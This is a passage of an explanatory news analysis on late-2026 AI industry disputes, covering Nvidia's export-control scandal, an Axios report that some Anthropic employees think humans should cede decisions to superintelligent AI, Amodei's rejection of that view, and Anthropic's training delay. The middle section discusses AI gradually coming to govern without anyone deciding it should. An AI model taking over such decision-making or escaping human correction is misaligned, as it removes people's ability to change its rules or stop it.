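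Treasury Secretary Bessent then criticized Nvidia, telling Fox News that if it were a bank with such a record, "a lot of the executives would be removed", and that its board should hire a chief executive from outside. Ma (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*, explains that Bessent meant Nvidia's compliance with export rules. The Information had reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over two years, and Bessent wanted to know whether Nvidia had used shell companies to get around the controls. He also said that the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies had wanted trade restrictions on Megaspeed for months, but that the decision was up to Lutnick's Commerce Department.

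Bessent did not mention Amodei's warnings, and the affair has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it is relevant to the dispute over chips. If the reports are accurate, the export controls were failing to stop many chips, which supports Amodei's demand for tighter controls. Huang's supporters could instead conclude that controls are hard to enforce and mostly lead buyers and sellers to hide the trade.

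Huang returned to Nvidia within eleven days. His allies in Silicon Valley had formed what one of them called a "war room" to lobby for his return, and Musk and other executives circulated a public letter. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and that Huang told staff he was "terribly sorry". *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that the share price jumped by roughly 30% when the market opened on 23 November.

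Huang kept the president's support through a scandal that could have ended his career. Trump probably would not have intervened for Amodei as he did for Huang, although his relations with Amodei had improved. Nvidia had less support elsewhere in Washington. Bessent had publicly described a "culture of non-compliance" at the company, and CBS News reports that Huang's reinstatement led to more scrutiny from Congress.

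Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving Huang, but neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation by the start of December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). There were no public charges or court filings at that point. The Commerce Department said it had acted "strictly by the book".

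### Handing decisions to AI

Executives had reportedly asked Amodei in September why he made AI sound so dangerous. In the next argument among AI leaders, in November, Anthropic faced the unfamiliar complaint that its people trusted AI too much.

Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Altman publicly supported keeping humans in charge but did not name Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

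Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is sensible because, although a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every minute, people can change its rules or take it off the road, which they might be unable to do with an AI that ran the government.

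Axios had described what some employees believe, and Amodei's denial described what he believes, so both accounts could be accurate. Axios stood by its story. The distinction between doing tasks and governing also becomes harder to apply as people give AI larger tasks. If someone let a model manage a hospital's budget and then a city's, it could end up governing in practice without anyone having decided that it should.

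Altman had himself called for slower development, so his part in this was not a break with Amodei over the slowdown. The usual reason for slowing down is to keep people in control, and two executives can agree about the pace while competing to sound more committed to human control. The dispute was also convenient for Meta, Wang's employer. Zuckerberg had spent September arguing against a slowdown, and Meta could now appear to be defending humanity against Anthropic.

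### The training delay

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

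Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes later models more powerful. The wait targets the feedback loop that Amodei blames for the acceleration since the summer. If each model helps to build the next, the wait will delay every generation slightly.

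This was the closest Amodei came to answering the charge that his warnings were only talk. Critics such as Karpf had pointed out that an industry-wide slowdown would suit Anthropic because it was in the lead. Delaying alone gives Anthropic no such benefit, since its rivals can use the six weeks to catch up, and the pause in releases may also cost it sales. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the training run would really have started in mid-November or December, and smaller-scale research continued throughout.

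The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay's length.

Three days looks like a surprisingly small gain from a six-week delay, but there are obvious reasons why most of the time would be lost. Other companies keep training, and one of them may reach the dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic's researchers also keep finding improvements during the six weeks, so the model they start in January should be better than one started earlier. In September Amodei had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At three days each, Anthropic would need more than 120 such delays to gain one year.

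Six weeks of work might still achieve Amodei's stated aim of making one company's next model safer and harder to steal, even if the rest of the world hardly slows down. But the estimate shows that a delay by a single company gives everyone very little extra time, which is why Amodei wanted rivals and governments to take part. Involving them is difficult and legally risky. According to a headline listed with 李's article, an antitrust suit brought in September had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown.

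Amodei also proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts thought the proposal would still allow dangerous progress. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," said Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. He and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards were in place.

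These critics came closest to defending Amodei's candor. They do not think he exaggerates, and Casar's bill makes sense only if something like his forecast is right. But they ask why someone who believes that forecast would settle for six weeks. A ban would also be difficult, because lawmakers would have to define "too powerful for humans to control" precisely enough for a court to apply, and rival countries would have to be persuaded to adopt the ban too.

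Huang, however, would find little to object to in the delay itself, which was close to what he had advised worried companies to do in September. Anthropic paused voluntarily and briefly, and its competitors and Nvidia's other customers were free to carry on.
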